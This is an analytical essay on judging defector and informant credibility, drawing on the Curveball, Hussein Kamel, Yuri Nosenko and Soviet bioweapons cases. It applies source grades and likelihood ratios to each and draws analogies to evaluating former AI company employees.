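Curveball had said that trailers moved in and out of buildings at Djerf al-Naddaf, east of Baghdad. In 2001 two foreign services pointed out that satellite images showed a wall across the route. Most analysts explained this away by deciding the wall was temporary, and some speculated that Iraq had put it up to deceive American intelligence. UN inspectors visited on 9 February 2003 and found that the wall was permanent.

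### Where the doubts stopped

Several people in the CIA had reasons to distrust Curveball before the war. In early 2001 the BND reported that he was "out of control" and it could not find him. In April 2002 another foreign service that was also receiving his reports told the CIA that it believed a significant part of them, but that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators. The WINPAC analysts received both warnings and remained confident in his reporting.

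The most serious warning is also the most disputed. Tyler Drumheller, who ran the CIA's European division, said that a BND representative told him over lunch in the autumn of 2002 that Curveball had suffered a nervous breakdown and might be a fabricator, and that the BND would deny this in public. According to Prados, Tenet wrote in his memoir that the representative later denied using the word "fabricator" and remembered saying only that Curveball was a single source whom nobody could verify. Even that milder version was incompatible with "high confidence".

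On 19 December 2002 the two sides met at CIA headquarters. Margaret Henoch, a manager in Drumheller's division, argued that the agency had never vetted Curveball, that his reports had improved suspiciously over time, and that he had become less helpful once he had the German equivalent of a green card. She said the corroboration proved only that he had been to certain places, and that some of his knowledge could have come from published material. The WINPAC analyst questioned whether Henoch knew the reporting well enough to judge it. The official who had called the meeting considered the analyst the expert on the case. His summary the next day described an "exhaustive review" that had found Curveball credible.

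At the end of January 2003 the CIA's station in Germany warned that the BND had not been able to verify Curveball's reports. On 3 February Drumheller's division wrote to the office of John McLaughlin, Tenet's deputy, that the Germans could not vouch for the information. Drumheller said he also raised the problem with McLaughlin in person, and with Tenet by telephone on the night before Secretary of State Colin Powell addressed the UN Security Council. McLaughlin did not remember any such meeting, and Tenet denied that they had discussed Curveball.

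The Silberman-Robb Commission, which took no testimony under oath, did not rule on who was right. It was confident that doubts had reached McLaughlin in some form, but noted that the criticism became milder whenever people put it in writing or passed it to a higher level. It found no evidence that anyone told Powell about the doubts, though he was trying to remove every questionable claim from his speech.

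Part of the explanation is that the people who knew about Curveball and the people who knew how important he was worked in different offices. Drumheller thought the German warning was "no big deal" because he assumed the agencies had plenty of other evidence. James Pavitt, the head of the CIA's human intelligence operations, said he did not realise how central Curveball was. Some people in WINPAC understood both his importance and his weaknesses, but did not tell Powell either.

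On 5 February 2003 Powell told the Security Council that an Iraqi chemical engineer had been present during production runs and at the site of the 1998 accident. Five senior BND officials later told Drogin and Goetz, writing for the *Los Angeles Times*, that Curveball had never claimed to have made germ weapons or seen anyone else make them, and that they had warned the Americans of this. Their account is hard to reconcile with the classified report, cited by the Commission, in which he claimed to have been present at the accident. The German officials had their own service's reputation to protect, so their account needs as much caution as the CIA's. Only the original interview records could settle the matter, and the BND refused to hand them over before the speech.

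### Four witnesses and a magazine article

Powell presented four human sources for the mobile plants: Curveball, a civil engineer, a source "in a position to know" and an Iraqi major who had defected.

The Iraqi National Congress, an exile group that campaigned for Saddam's removal, had introduced the major to the DIA. In early 2002 he reported that Iraq had decided in 1996 to set up mobile laboratories. A foreign intelligence service and the CIA soon judged that he had made this up, and in May 2002 Defense HUMINT issued a notice labeling him a fabricator. But the agency did not recall his report, which stayed in the analysts' databases with no warning attached, and by July analysts were using it again.

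The October estimate took his claim from an article in *Vanity Fair*, which had quoted him as an unnamed defector. The agencies had already rejected the major when he came through the DIA, and his story then came back to them through the magazine, an example of circular reporting. In February 2003 a Defense HUMINT official who knew about the notice attended two meetings to check Powell's speech, but said nothing because he did not realise that the passage under discussion came from the major.

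The other two sources were hardly better. The civil engineer, another asylum seeker, gave a single report in June 2001. He contradicted it in October 2003, but the DIA did not recall it. The fourth source also gave one report, and the CIA later discovered that he was not its direct source.

The method from the skipped safety test shows how much the miscounting matters. Suppose a reader in 2002 started with a 20% probability that Iraq had mobile plants, and assigned a likelihood ratio of 8 to a good witness and 2 to a witness with a strong reason to make things up.

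| How the reader treats the sources | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Four good, independent witnesses | 1,024 to 1 | 99.9% |
| Three, after removing the known fabricator | 128 to 1 | 99.2% |
| The same three as unexamined witnesses with something to gain | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| Curveball alone, on the same terms | 1 to 2 | 33% |

Removing the fabricator hardly changes the result. Almost all of the false certainty comes from treating three people as good witnesses when the agencies had not properly examined them.

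Agreement among governments was partly circular as well. Western services had exchanged reports, and even analysis, without revealing their sources, which the Silberman-Robb Commission considered one reason they seemed unanimous about Iraq. The evidence became circular again after the invasion, when coalition forces found two suspicious trailers. In April 2003 Curveball picked out parts in photographs of them that were similar to those he had described. In May the CIA cited the trailers as evidence of a hidden weapons programme. The Iraq Survey Group later found that they were almost certainly built to make hydrogen.

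The original idea of mobile laboratories may have been circular too. *Iraq's Biowar Labs Mystery Solved* (2006) describes Leitenberg's suggestion that it may trace back to 1998, when Scott Ritter, a UN inspector, told Ahmed Chalabi, who led the Iraqi National Congress, that he suspected Iraq of having such laboratories. If the idea then spread among exiles, an inspector's guess could have come back as a defector's testimony. Nobody has shown that this happened, and the CIA found no link between Curveball and Chalabi's group.

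### The collapse of the story and the 2011 admission

In the summer of 2003, WINPAC analysts went to Iraq to check Curveball's account. The people he had named as designers of the mobile plants denied knowing of any such project, and none of them knew who he was. His former supervisors said their office had fired him in 1995, the year he claimed it had begun the secret programme. Travel records confirmed his family's statement that he was abroad when the fatal accident supposedly happened.

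The CIA finally questioned Curveball in March 2004. He could not explain the wall, and the agency withdrew his reports in May. One analyst who had argued in late 2003 that Curveball was lying told the Commission's staff that his office director had accused him of bias and that he was later asked to leave WINPAC.

In 2011 Curveball told the *Guardian* that he had invented the story to bring down Saddam's government, as RFE/RL reported. He was proud of it, he said, but he also told the paper, "Maybe I was right, maybe I was not right." He admitted the lie again in a BBC interview the next year, according to RNZ's *US source admits lying over Iraq's WMDs* (2012).

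Curveball's admission that he lied is more credible than his claim that he did it out of patriotism. Travel records and the search of Iraq support the admission, so it would be safe to believe even from a habitual liar. Only his own word supports the patriotic motive, which flatters him. The CIA thought he wanted permanent asylum. German officials had in effect told him to wait his turn, and he then offered information about his work. Henoch's observation that he became less helpful once he could stay in Germany fits the CIA's explanation better.

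### What Hussein Kamel told the inspectors

Hussein Kamel had run Iraq's military industries, including its programmes for banned weapons, before he fled to Jordan in August 1995. On the evening of 22 August he met for about three hours in Amman with Rolf Ekeus, who chaired UNSCOM, the UN body responsible for disarming Iraq. Nikita Smidovich of UNSCOM and Maurizio Zifferero of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) also attended. UNSCOM's *Note for the File* consists of Smidovich's notes on the interpreted conversation, so it is not a verbatim transcript.

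Kamel said Iraq had worked on anthrax and had put biological agents into bombs and a few missile warheads. It had filled bombs with VX, a nerve agent, in the last days of its war with Iran in the 1980s. Asked whether nuclear work was continuing, he said no, although blueprints survived on microfiche. He said he had ordered the destruction of all chemical weapons, and added, "All weapons - biological, chemical, missile, nuclear were destroyed."

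Kamel also said that Iraq had kept blueprints and moulds for making missiles, and that special forces were hiding two Russian launchers. When Smidovich asked why Iraq would keep launchers without missiles, Kamel called it the first step towards resuming production. A major who had defected with him joined the meeting and confirmed that two moulds had been on his farm until 1992, but knew nothing about the launchers.

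Few defectors have had better access than Kamel. The inspectors also had a small test of his honesty. Zifferero showed him a document addressed to him that the IAEA had already concluded was a forgery, and Kamel called it false and pointed out mistakes in it.

There were still reasons to be cautious about Kamel's testimony. He had served for years in a government whose policy was to hide weapons from inspectors. He told the inspectors that he had taken no part in its wrongdoing, but Time's *Inside Saddam's Brutal Regime* held him responsible for the brutal repression of Shi'ites and Kurds. It also judged that he was almost certainly lying when he denied meeting the CIA. His motives for leaving were mixed, since he had been feuding with Saddam's son Uday over money and power, according to the Middle East Quarterly. Because he hoped for a political future, he might not have wanted the world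 to think that he had left an arsenal behind.

His account of the destruction was also inconsistent. He said it took place after inspections began and, moments later, said it took place before the inspectors arrived. Smidovich told him that UNSCOM had found no traces of the destruction.

On the other hand, a defector who wanted foreign help against Saddam had more to gain from saying the weapons still existed. Kamel also volunteered information about the launchers and moulds, which a person trying to clear Iraq would have left out. The doubts about Kamel justified rating him C as a source, and the lack of physical evidence justified rating his claim 3.

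After Kamel defected, Iraq admitted making large quantities of biological agents before the 1991 Gulf War and released a large cache of documents. This supported what he had said about past production, but what he had said about destruction was confirmed only after 2003. The Iraq Survey Group concluded that Saddam had ordered Kamel himself to destroy the biological stocks in 1991, that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons the same year, and that it had not tried to revive its nuclear programme. It also concluded that Iraq had filled three bombs with VX during the war with Iran, which Kamel had disclosed and Iraq had denied.

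### Half of a true account

In a speech on 26 August 2002, Vice President Dick Cheney said that Saddam had resumed his efforts to acquire nuclear weapons, citing testimony from defectors, including Saddam's son-in-law, Kamel. Kamel could not have known about any such effort in 2002, because Saddam's relatives had killed him in February 1996, within days of his return to Iraq. In 1995 he had told the IAEA that nuclear work was not continuing.

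President Bush used the defection more accurately on 7 October 2002, when he correctly said that it had forced Iraq to admit making more than 30,000 litres of anthrax and other biological agents. But he did not add that the defector had said they had been destroyed, so his audience would naturally have wondered where the 30,000 litres were.

The public could not learn what Cheney and Bush had omitted, because UNSCOM had kept the interview confidential. According to Democracy Now!, *Newsweek* disclosed it shortly before the invasion and reported that the inspectors had stayed quiet to bluff Saddam into revealing more. A CIA spokesman called the story "incorrect, bogus, wrong, untrue". The notes have since confirmed *Newsweek*'s account of what Kamel told the inspectors. They do not show what he told the CIA, or whether Cheney and Bush knew about this part of his testimony.

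Opponents of the war could make the same mistake in reverse by quoting only the sentence about destruction. Asia Times' *Selective reading and choice friends* (2003) avoided this by also quoting what Kamel had said about the surviving blueprints and moulds. In his full account, the government had destroyed its weapons but kept some of the means to make new ones.

### The grades

| Claim | Grade at the time | Grade after the war |
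|---|---|---|
| Curveball: Iraq makes germ weapons in mobile plants | F3 in 2000, D3 by February 2003 | E5 |
| Curveball: trailers used the site at Djerf al-Naddaf | F5 in 2001 | E5 |
| Curveball: he was present at a fatal accident in 1998 | F6 | E5 |
| The Iraqi major: Iraq set up mobile laboratories | E3 when the estimate used it | E5 |
| Kamel: Iraq destroyed its banned weapons | C3 | C1 |
| Kamel: Iraq kept blueprints and moulds | C3 | C2 |

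Before the war, Curveball's claim about mobile plants deserved a credibility rating of 3. It was plausible and fitted Iraq's history of concealment, but analysts had no good reason to consider it more credible. His account of one site deserved a 5 as soon as analysts saw the images of the wall that contradicted it. Kamel's reliability rating stays at C after the war because the search confirmed his claim without removing the doubts about his character.

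The agencies were wrong to accept Curveball as a source when none of them had examined him. They should have insisted on questioning him or, failing that, written an F beside his name and told every reader why. Powell would then at least have known that the CIA had never interviewed the eyewitness in his speech.

Grading Bush's statement about the 30,000 litres would not have prevented the misuse of Kamel's testimony. The statement would have received a high grade, but it still left listeners with a false impression. The remedy is to read the whole account and grade its other important claims, especially those inconvenient for the person quoting it. A newspaper could mislead its readers in the same way by quoting a former AI researcher's description of a dangerous test result and omitting her statement that the company fixed the problem before release.

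### How much political demand explains

The Silberman-Robb Commission found no evidence that analysts had changed any judgement because of political pressure. Every analyst it asked denied doing so, and the CIA's ombudsman had reached the same conclusion. The commission blamed poor methods and the widespread assumption, based on Saddam's past conduct, that he still had weapons. But it also described a climate in which analysts expected war, and it believed some of them thought conclusions outside the consensus would be unwelcome.

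Critics considered this too generous. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) argued that the sudden change in the agencies' judgements in 2002 suggested, but did not prove, that policymakers had unduly influenced them. The official inquiries also had limits. Bush's order did not authorise the Commission to examine how officials had used the intelligence. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) left officials' public statements to a second phase, and the White House refused the committee's request to see the president's daily intelligence briefs.

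The Commission's evidence on pressure also came largely from analysts describing their own conduct, and they had a reason to deny that they had given in. Their denials are probably honest, but people often do not notice when they adjust to what their superiors expect.

The dates suggest that political demand was not what first led the agencies to believe Curveball. The agencies began raising their estimates because of his reports in 2000, under President Clinton and before the attacks of September 2001. Demand explains more of what happened in the last weeks before the war. On 24 January 2003 the CIA asked the BND for transcripts of his interviews because Bush intended to use the information in a speech five days later. By the time the agency tried to look at the basic evidence, the White House's plans were well advanced and withdrawing the claim would have been embarrassing.

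Political demand is a more likely explanation for the selective use of Kamel's testimony, since Cheney and Bush were making a case for confronting Iraq and his statement that the weapons had been destroyed weakened it. But their speechwriters may have worked from summaries that already omitted that statement. Even the Commission described Kamel's "damning revelations" about VX in its account of how his defection changed estimates of Iraq's chemical weapons, and did not mention there that he had reported the weapons destroyed.

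## Yuri Nosenko, a genuine defector held as a plant

American intelligence agencies trusted Curveball without examining him. Almost forty years earlier, the CIA had made the opposite mistake with Yuri Nosenko, an officer of the KGB, the Soviet security service. The agency decided the KGB had sent him to deceive it, and kept him in solitary confinement for three and a half years before concluding that he was a genuine defector.

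Much of the public record comes from two CIA men who disagreed about almost everything. John Hart, who had retired, reviewed the case for the agency in 1976 and testified about it in September 1978 to a House committee investigating President Kennedy's assassination. Tennent Bagley, who had run the case from 1962 to 1967, rebutted him before the same committee two months later. Neither was a neutral witness, because Hart spoke for an agency that by then employed Nosenko and Bagley was defending his own conduct.

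### The first contact and Golitsyn's theory

In June 1962 Nosenko was in Geneva to watch over the Soviet delegates at disarmament talks. He approached an American diplomat, who passed him to the CIA. According to the House Select Committee on Assassinations' *Testimony of John Hart*, Nosenko visited four or five bars before each meeting to make sure nobody was following him, had a scotch in each, and drank more with his questioners. Bagley, one of the two officers who met him, cabled Washington that Nosenko had "conclusively proved his bona fides".

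Bagley was not fluent in Russian, but the CIA's "transcripts" came from his notes rather than the tapes. Another Soviet defector later compared the transcripts with the tapes and found about 150 discrepancies in a quick check. For example, Nosenko had mentioned attending the Frunze naval preparatory school, but the transcript listed him as a graduate of the Frunze Military Academy, roughly the Soviet West Point. The CIA then counted this against him as a lie.

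Back in Washington, Bagley read the reports of Anatoly Golitsyn, a KGB officer who had defected in late 1961, and changed his mind about Nosenko. Golitsyn's information had helped expose several Soviet spies, including Kim Philby of British intelligence. But a psychiatrist and a clinical psychologist had separately diagnosed him as paranoid. He believed that the KGB was using agents high in Western governments to run an enormous deception, and that the Soviet Union's quarrel with China was part of it.

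Golitsyn expected the KGB to send someone to discredit him. Hart read the committee a report of a conversation in which Golitsyn said the KGB could let an officer from his own field tell the Americans everything the officer knew. This would contradict some of Golitsyn's leads, lay false trails and protect the remaining Soviet spies.

This explanation made the theory almost impossible to refute. Accurate information from a defector normally suggests that he is genuine, but if the KGB might let a plant reveal everything, accurate information is about as likely from a plant as from an honest man, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Hart told the House Select Committee on Assassinations that when a Soviet source said Nosenko was truthful, the investigators took this as evidence that the KGB controlled that source too. The CIA later traced this "monster plot" theory to Golitsyn's speculation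 and acknowledged that many people in authority at the agency and the FBI had accepted it.

### Oswald, the defection and the cell

Nosenko returned to Geneva in January 1964, determined not to go home. He said he had dealt with the KGB's file on Lee Harvey Oswald, the former Marine who had lived in the Soviet Union before shooting President Kennedy in November 1963. Nosenko said the KGB had found Oswald unstable and of no interest, and had neither recruited nor questioned him.

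Bagley already suspected a trap but hid his suspicion. On 30 January he told Nosenko that the Director had approved a payment of $50,000 and a contract worth $25,000 a year, with at least $10,000 more for helping to catch a spy. Nosenko reached the United States in February. On 4 April the CIA gave him a polygraph test and staged his arrest. It had instructed the examiner beforehand to say that Nosenko had failed. The examiner also attached a device that supposedly read brainwaves, just to frighten him. Senior officials learned only that the test had produced significant reactions.

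The CIA first held Nosenko in a house near Washington and then in a windowless concrete vault, ten or twelve feet square, that it built for him elsewhere. The guards wore earphones when they watched television so that he would not hear it. He made calendars out of lint to keep track of the date and a chess set out of threads from his clothes, but the guards confiscated the chess set. Hart calculated that interrogators questioned him on only 292 of his 1,277 days in confinement. The rest of the time, they left him alone, hoping isolation would make him confess.

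Bagley (1978) gave another account in *Prepared Testimony of Mr. Tennent H. Bagley*, saying that Nosenko had avoided serious questioning while he was free, that the CIA's leaders and the Justice Department had approved the detention, and that nobody had ever touched or threatened him. The CIA had expected the detention to last weeks, or two months at most. Bagley also pointed out that if Nosenko was a plant, Oswald might have been a KGB agent, and that the commission investigating the assassination had to report within months.

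In August 1966 Richard Helms, the new Director, lost patience and gave the investigators 60 days to finish. He refused them permission to use sodium amytal, a supposed truth drug, so they turned to the polygraph again and kept Nosenko on the machine for more than 28 hours over ten days. A year later Helms transferred the case to the CIA's Office of Security. Its 1968 report cleared Nosenko, and the agency compensated him and hired him as a consultant. Hart reviewed the case in 1976, reading ten safes full of documents with four assistants. He reached the same conclusion and condemned the CIA's treatment of Nosenko.

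### Heuer's five methods

"Nosenko: Five Paths to Judgment", a 1987 article by the CIA officer Richards Heuer in the agency's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, uses the case to compare five methods of detecting deception, based on motive, anomalies and inconsistencies, a litmus test, cost accounting and a predictive test. Heuer, who later became known for his work on analysts' thinking errors, considered Nosenko genuine. The comparison is useful here because CIA officers working from the same files reached opposite verdicts, depending largely on which kind of evidence they put first.

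An investigator using the first method looks for a motive to deceive, and on motive alone Nosenko looked like a plant. The KGB had several reasons to send one. Golitsyn's defection threatened its spies, and a KGB paper of the period recommended using disinformation to discredit authentic information the enemy had obtained. After Kennedy's assassination, Moscow also wanted Americans to believe it had nothing to do with Oswald.

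This method is weak because the KGB would have wanted to deceive the CIA whether or not Nosenko was part of the plan. Motive is a reason to consider deception, but it does not distinguish a plant from a real defector. Motives are also easy to add as a case develops. A wish to reassure Americans about Oswald cannot explain why Nosenko approached the CIA 17 months before the assassination, so those who suspected him needed one motive for 1962 and another for 1964.

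The second method looks for anomalies and inconsistencies, and Nosenko provided plenty. In 1964 he told the CIA that the KGB had not kept Oswald under surveillance, and he told the FBI that he had thoroughly reviewed the file. In 1978 he said the KGB had watched Oswald heavily, filling so many volumes that he could not read them all. He also said that two psychiatrists had found Oswald mentally unstable. In the House Select Committee on Assassinations' *Oswald in the Soviet Union* (1979), a committee lawyer shows him a Soviet hospital record stating that Oswald had no psychiatric symptoms. Nosenko replies that the KGB could fabricate any document, the kind of answer his accusers had used against him.

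Bagley remembered Nosenko telling at least twenty clear untruths and concluded that he was reciting a story he had learned. The strength of that inference depends on how often honest defectors contradict themselves, which nobody had measured.

### Why inconsistencies prove little without a baseline

A contradiction is evidence of deceit only if liars contradict themselves more often than honest people do. If 80% of plants and 10% of genuine defectors contradict themselves on something important, the likelihood ratio is 8, and a contradiction raises a 20% suspicion that a defector is a plant to 67%. If 100% of plants and 90% of genuine defectors do, the ratio is about 1.1, and the suspicion rises only to 22%.

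The amount of questioning also matters. If an honest man has a 1% chance each day of contradicting himself on an important point, he has about a 95% chance of doing so at least once over 292 days. Few other defectors can have faced so many hostile sessions, so Nosenko would have looked worse in a comparison with them even if he was equally honest. Drink and inaccurate transcripts added errors, and a 1964 psychological test found that memory was the weakest part of his intelligence.

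The CIA held inconsistencies against Nosenko but excused them in Golitsyn, another defector. Hart testified that Golitsyn had changed his story several times. When the Soviet Bloc Division drafted a report suggesting that Golitsyn had contradicted himself about Nosenko's past, James Angleton, the head of counterintelligence, objected to sending it to the FBI.

Research on ordinary witnesses suggests that honest people often give inconsistent accounts. *Untested assumptions*, a review of the psychology behind legal judgements of credibility, describes a study by Herlihy, Scragg and Turner of refugees who had already received protection and had no reason to deceive anyone. Their accounts still differed between interviews, more in peripheral details than in central ones. Refugees with more symptoms of post-traumatic stress and longer gaps between interviews had more discrepancies, so trauma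 may make an honest witness seem less credible.

The kind of inconsistency also matters. In an experiment by Gilbert and Fisher, reported in *The effect of credibility assessment techniques on consistency and subsequent memory*, details that witnesses gave twice were 95% accurate, details they left out the second time were 93% accurate, and details they added later were 87% accurate. Details that contradicted each other were only 49% accurate. But a few contradictions are little reason to doubt the rest of an account. *Consistency across Repeated Eyewitness Interviews* notes that consistency has little or no relation to a witness's overall accuracy, although police officers and lawyers tend to believe otherwise.

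Nosenko's contradictions about surveillance therefore justified distrusting what he said about surveillance. They were poor evidence that the KGB had sent him.

### Letting one source grade another

The third method, the litmus test, compares a suspect source with one known to be reliable. The CIA compared Nosenko with Golitsyn, and Nosenko failed.

The method works only if the reference has earned trust on the point in question, and Golitsyn had not. He knew KGB operations first-hand, but he only inferred that Nosenko was a plant, and he had a stake in that conclusion because Nosenko's information competed with his own. The CIA then gave him Nosenko's tapes and debriefings and let him suggest questions without Nosenko's knowledge. After that, his opinion was no longer independent, because he could shape the questions and then cite the answers as proof.

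Bagley denied that Golitsyn's theories had started the suspicion. He testified that he was alarmed because about a dozen of Nosenko's reports covered the same matters as Golitsyn's and tended to deflect Golitsyn's leads. This is a better argument than simply taking Golitsyn's word, but it still assumes Golitsyn was right wherever the two men differed. We would also expect two officers who had worked in the same service to know about some of the same operations.

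Judging by a different reference could reverse the verdict. According to Hart, FBI director J. Edgar Hoover thought that Nosenko was genuine and Golitsyn was the provocateur. The FBI told the committee only that it had accepted Nosenko's statements about Oswald at face value and had taken no position on whether they were true.

Nosenko had reported that the KGB was bugging the American embassy in Moscow. When workers tore out walls, pipes and radiators, they found 52 microphones. Physical evidence like this is a much better test of a defector's report than another defector, because people can check it without judging the first defector's character.

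### Cost and prediction

The microphones are also the main evidence in the fourth method, cost accounting, which means estimating how much an enemy would have had to sacrifice for the deception. Hart said 42 of them were still working, and Heuer said 47. Nosenko's information also led to the conviction of a Soviet spy in a Western European government. Hart knew of no case in which the KGB had given away secrets this valuable to establish a false defector, so this method suggested that Nosenko was genuine.

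Bagley answered that the KGB had already lost both secrets. Golitsyn had told the CIA the approximate location of some of the microphones six months earlier, and he also knew about the spy's reports, though not his name. The KGB had stopped contacting the spy after Golitsyn defected. Bagley was right to count only what Nosenko added as a loss to the KGB, and this weakens Hart's case. The KGB also had nothing to lose by leaving the microphones on until someone found them, so the fact that they were still working does not settle the matter.

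Even so, Nosenko probably gave the Americans more than a plant needed to. Bagley conceded that one item from Nosenko helped catch the spy sooner. In March 1964, the officers who suspected Nosenko described his intelligence as "practically nil". A later CIA memorandum called this incorrect and noted that they had consulted none of the three people in the CIA's clandestine service who were qualified to judge. Assessing what the Soviets lost through his disclosures was more useful here than examining his motives or the inconsistencies in his story, but it required an honest estimate from someone who was not trying to prove a case.

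The fifth method, the predictive test, is to derive different predictions from each theory and see which come true. Those who thought Nosenko was a plant expected him to confess, and he never did. Bagley also wrote that freeing him would have "devastating consequences". When Hart asked in 1976 what he had meant, Bagley said that there had been no such consequences, so it was pointless to discuss what might have happened. Bagley complained that Hart had taken the phrase out of context, but as a prediction it failed. On the other side, the CIA worked with Nosenko for years, and Stansfield Turner, a later Director, called him "invaluable in exploring counter-intelligence leads", according to Volodarsky and Gordievsky.

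The test worked because Nosenko could have failed it. But it takes years, and skeptics can still explain away the result, since a plant with nothing left to do might also behave like a model consultant. It would have helped if Bagley had written down in 1964 what he would expect to see if his suspicions were wrong.

### Bagley's dissent

Bagley did not change his mind. In his testimony he considered six explanations for Nosenko's claim that the KGB had never spoken to Oswald. Nosenko might have been telling the truth, misremembering, exaggerating, making it up, or unaware of the whole story. Bagley rejected these five, which left the sixth, that Nosenko was carrying a message from the Soviet leadership.

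His evidence that the claim was false is strong. In 1953 the KGB questioned a Finnish couple for eleven months after they crossed the border asking for citizenship, then sent them to a camp. It is hard to believe that the same service showed no interest in Oswald, a former Marine who had worked with radar. Oswald told the American consul in Moscow that he had offered to tell a Soviet official what he knew about radar.

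Hart agreed that the story was incredible and advised the committee to ignore everything Nosenko said about Oswald. But he thought Nosenko believed it, since secret service officers often do not know what their colleagues are doing. Hart had run the CIA's Cuban task force and sincerely denied that the agency had tried to kill Fidel Castro, because he did not know about the attempts. Bagley replied that Nosenko claimed to have taken part in the decisions about Oswald and would have known if anyone had questioned Oswald.

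This is a good reply to Hart, but it does not establish the sixth explanation. Nosenko may have exaggerated his part in the Oswald case and then been unable to back down, since his special knowledge gave the CIA a reason to value him. Bagley thought a man in detention would have dropped a boast, but admitting to one would have looked like the start of the confession his interrogators wanted. A planned message should also have been more believable. The KGB could have told Nosenko to say that it had questioned Oswald and found him useless. Bagley himself called the message crude and admitted he could only guess why Moscow would have sent it.

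He also treated every outcome as evidence against Nosenko. He took changes in detail as a sign that Nosenko had memorised his story, and put his refusal to change the main point down to KGB discipline. It is hard to see what an honest man could have said to satisfy him.

Bagley returned to the case in *Spy Wars* (2007) and won over some readers. The columnist David Ignatius wrote in *A Ghost of the Cold War* that nobody could read the book without doubting Nosenko. The Washington Times (2007) found Bagley's case strongly argued but thought an outsider who had not read the files would be foolish to take sides. MuckRock's *CIA abandoned logic to clear Soviet defector Yuri Nosenko* argues that the criteria the CIA used to clear him in 1968 now suggest he was not genuine.

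The House committee was certain that Nosenko had lied about Oswald, in 1964, in 1978 or both times, but could not decide whether he was a genuine defector. According to MuckRock, the CIA gave the committee a rewritten version of Hart's study that mentioned neither Kennedy nor Nosenko's claim about the Oswald file.

Nosenko was probably a genuine defector who told at least one false story. The two-part grade allows for that, but both sides at the CIA tended to treat his honesty and the Oswald story as one question.

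| Claim | Grade at the time | Grade now |
|---|---|---|
| Nosenko: the KGB is bugging the American embassy | C2 | C1 |
| Nosenko: the KGB did not recruit Oswald | C3 | C3 |
| Nosenko: the KGB never questioned Oswald | C4 | C4 |
| Golitsyn: Nosenko is a plant | C3 | D5 |

Golitsyn's reliability grade falls because he also inferred, wrongly, that the Sino-Soviet split was a ruse. By 1969, Soviet and Chinese troops were fighting on their border.

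### The cost of rejecting a true source

The confinement harmed Nosenko most, but the CIA also lost information he could have given it. Hart found that nobody questioned him for 77% of that time. The House committee concluded that the CIA's treatment had virtually ruined him as a source on the assassination. Anything he said afterward could have been a result of isolation or fear, so even investigators who thought him honest could not rely on it.

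The theory also spread to other cases, since anyone who vouched for Nosenko came under suspicion. Nobody has calculated the total damage. Hart, who studied the case for the CIA, had no time to examine in depth how it affected the agency's other Soviet sources, and the people he consulted disagreed about it. Careers suffered too. According to *Remembering Richards J Heuer*, Heuer feared in 1975 that his position on Nosenko would block his promotion in operations, and he moved to the analytical side of the agency.

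The CIA could have avoided most of this without deciding whether to trust Nosenko. It could have searched for the microphones whatever his motives, kept him away from secrets, and marked his statements about Oswald as unconfirmed. Rejecting a source outright makes sense only when accepting any of his claims would be dangerous and nobody can check them.

### Questions for a former employee of an AI company

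An outsider can ask someone who has left an AI company the same five kinds of question, but cannot detain or polygraph them.

| Method | Question | How the answer can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Motive | What do you gain if people believe this, and would a milder story have gained you as much? | Almost everyone who leaves has some motive, and so do those who stay |
| Inconsistencies | What has changed since you first told this, and what did you write down at the time? | Honest people also add and lose details, especially over many interviews |
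| Litmus test | Which undisputed document or company admission can we compare with your account? | Another former employee's approval is not an undisputed fact |
| Cost accounting | What did you give up or risk by saying this, and how much of it was already public? | A person may have given up shares or a salary for other reasons |
| Predictive test | If you are right, what should we see within a year, and what would show that you are wrong? | The company may change course because of the warning |

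The inconsistency question needs a baseline more than the others do. A reporter who finds three errors in a former engineer's account of a meeting could ask two other attendees whom nobody doubts to describe it. If they also make three errors each, the engineer's mistakes mean very little.

A journalist who already trusts one former employee may put that person in Golitsyn's role by asking whether the next one is credible, and may even show the first source the new account. The journalist can reasonably ask the first source about facts, such as whether the newcomer worked on a particular team. But asking whether the newcomer is honest gives the first source control over which later witnesses the public hears, and means that any agreement between the two is no longer independent evidence.

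## Soviet biological weapons scientists: Vladimir Pasechnik and Ken Alibek

Vladimir Pasechnik went to Britain in 1989, and Kanatjan Alibekov, later known as Ken Alibek, went to the United States in 1992. Both had been technical managers in a secret Soviet weapons programme and described work they had supervised, so they resemble former AI researchers more closely than Yuri Nosenko does. Western governments also handled them better than the CIA handled Nosenko, when it spent years arguing about whether he was genuine and much less time checking what he knew. The two scientists' main claim, that the Soviet Union was developing germ weapons on a huge scale, was true. But Alibek went on making claims for years, some about places where he had never worked and some about events after he had left.

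The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, in April 1972. A few months earlier, its leaders had approved a massive expansion of their own programme, according to Milton Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014). Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas wrote the fullest history of the programme in 2012. They estimated that it had a workforce of 65,000, according to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* in Strategic Studies Quarterly.

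### What each man could see

Both men worked for Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that existed largely to develop weapons. Pasechnik directed one of its main institutes, in Leningrad. By 1983 Alibek was running a plant that grew tularemia bacteria, according to Hollon's *Ken Alibek*, and from 1988 to 1992 he was Biopreparat's first deputy director. Pasechnik could therefore describe one institute in detail, while Alibek could describe how the institutes fitted together.

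Neither man knew the military side of the programme well. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016), a study for the US National Defense University, explains that the programme was even more secret than the nuclear one because it broke a treaty. Only people with a special clearance could know about it, and even Biopreparat's managers ranked too low to learn how the leadership made its decisions. The Ministry of Defence ran its own laboratories, and Biopreparat's scientists learned some of what happened there from military colleagues, at work or socially.

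Pasechnik knew his own institute first-hand, but his account of how the program's expansion began was hearsay. He said that Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, had written a memorandum urging the leadership to apply modern biotechnology to weapons. Pasechnik never read it, and friends at the Academy of Sciences told him roughly what it contained. Nearly all the former weapons scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed agreed that Ovchinnikov was the most influential advocate, but they may have heard the same stories.

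Insiders also held false beliefs that their employer had taught them. Every scientist Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed had attended KGB briefings claiming that the United States was still developing biological weapons, although President Nixon had ended the American programme in 1969. Some thought the briefings crude. Alibek believed the claim until he toured the abandoned American sites in 1991. Employees of an AI company are in a similar position when their managers tell them that a rival is ignoring safety, and the claim is still second-hand if they repeat it after resigning.

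### The dispute over Sverdlovsk

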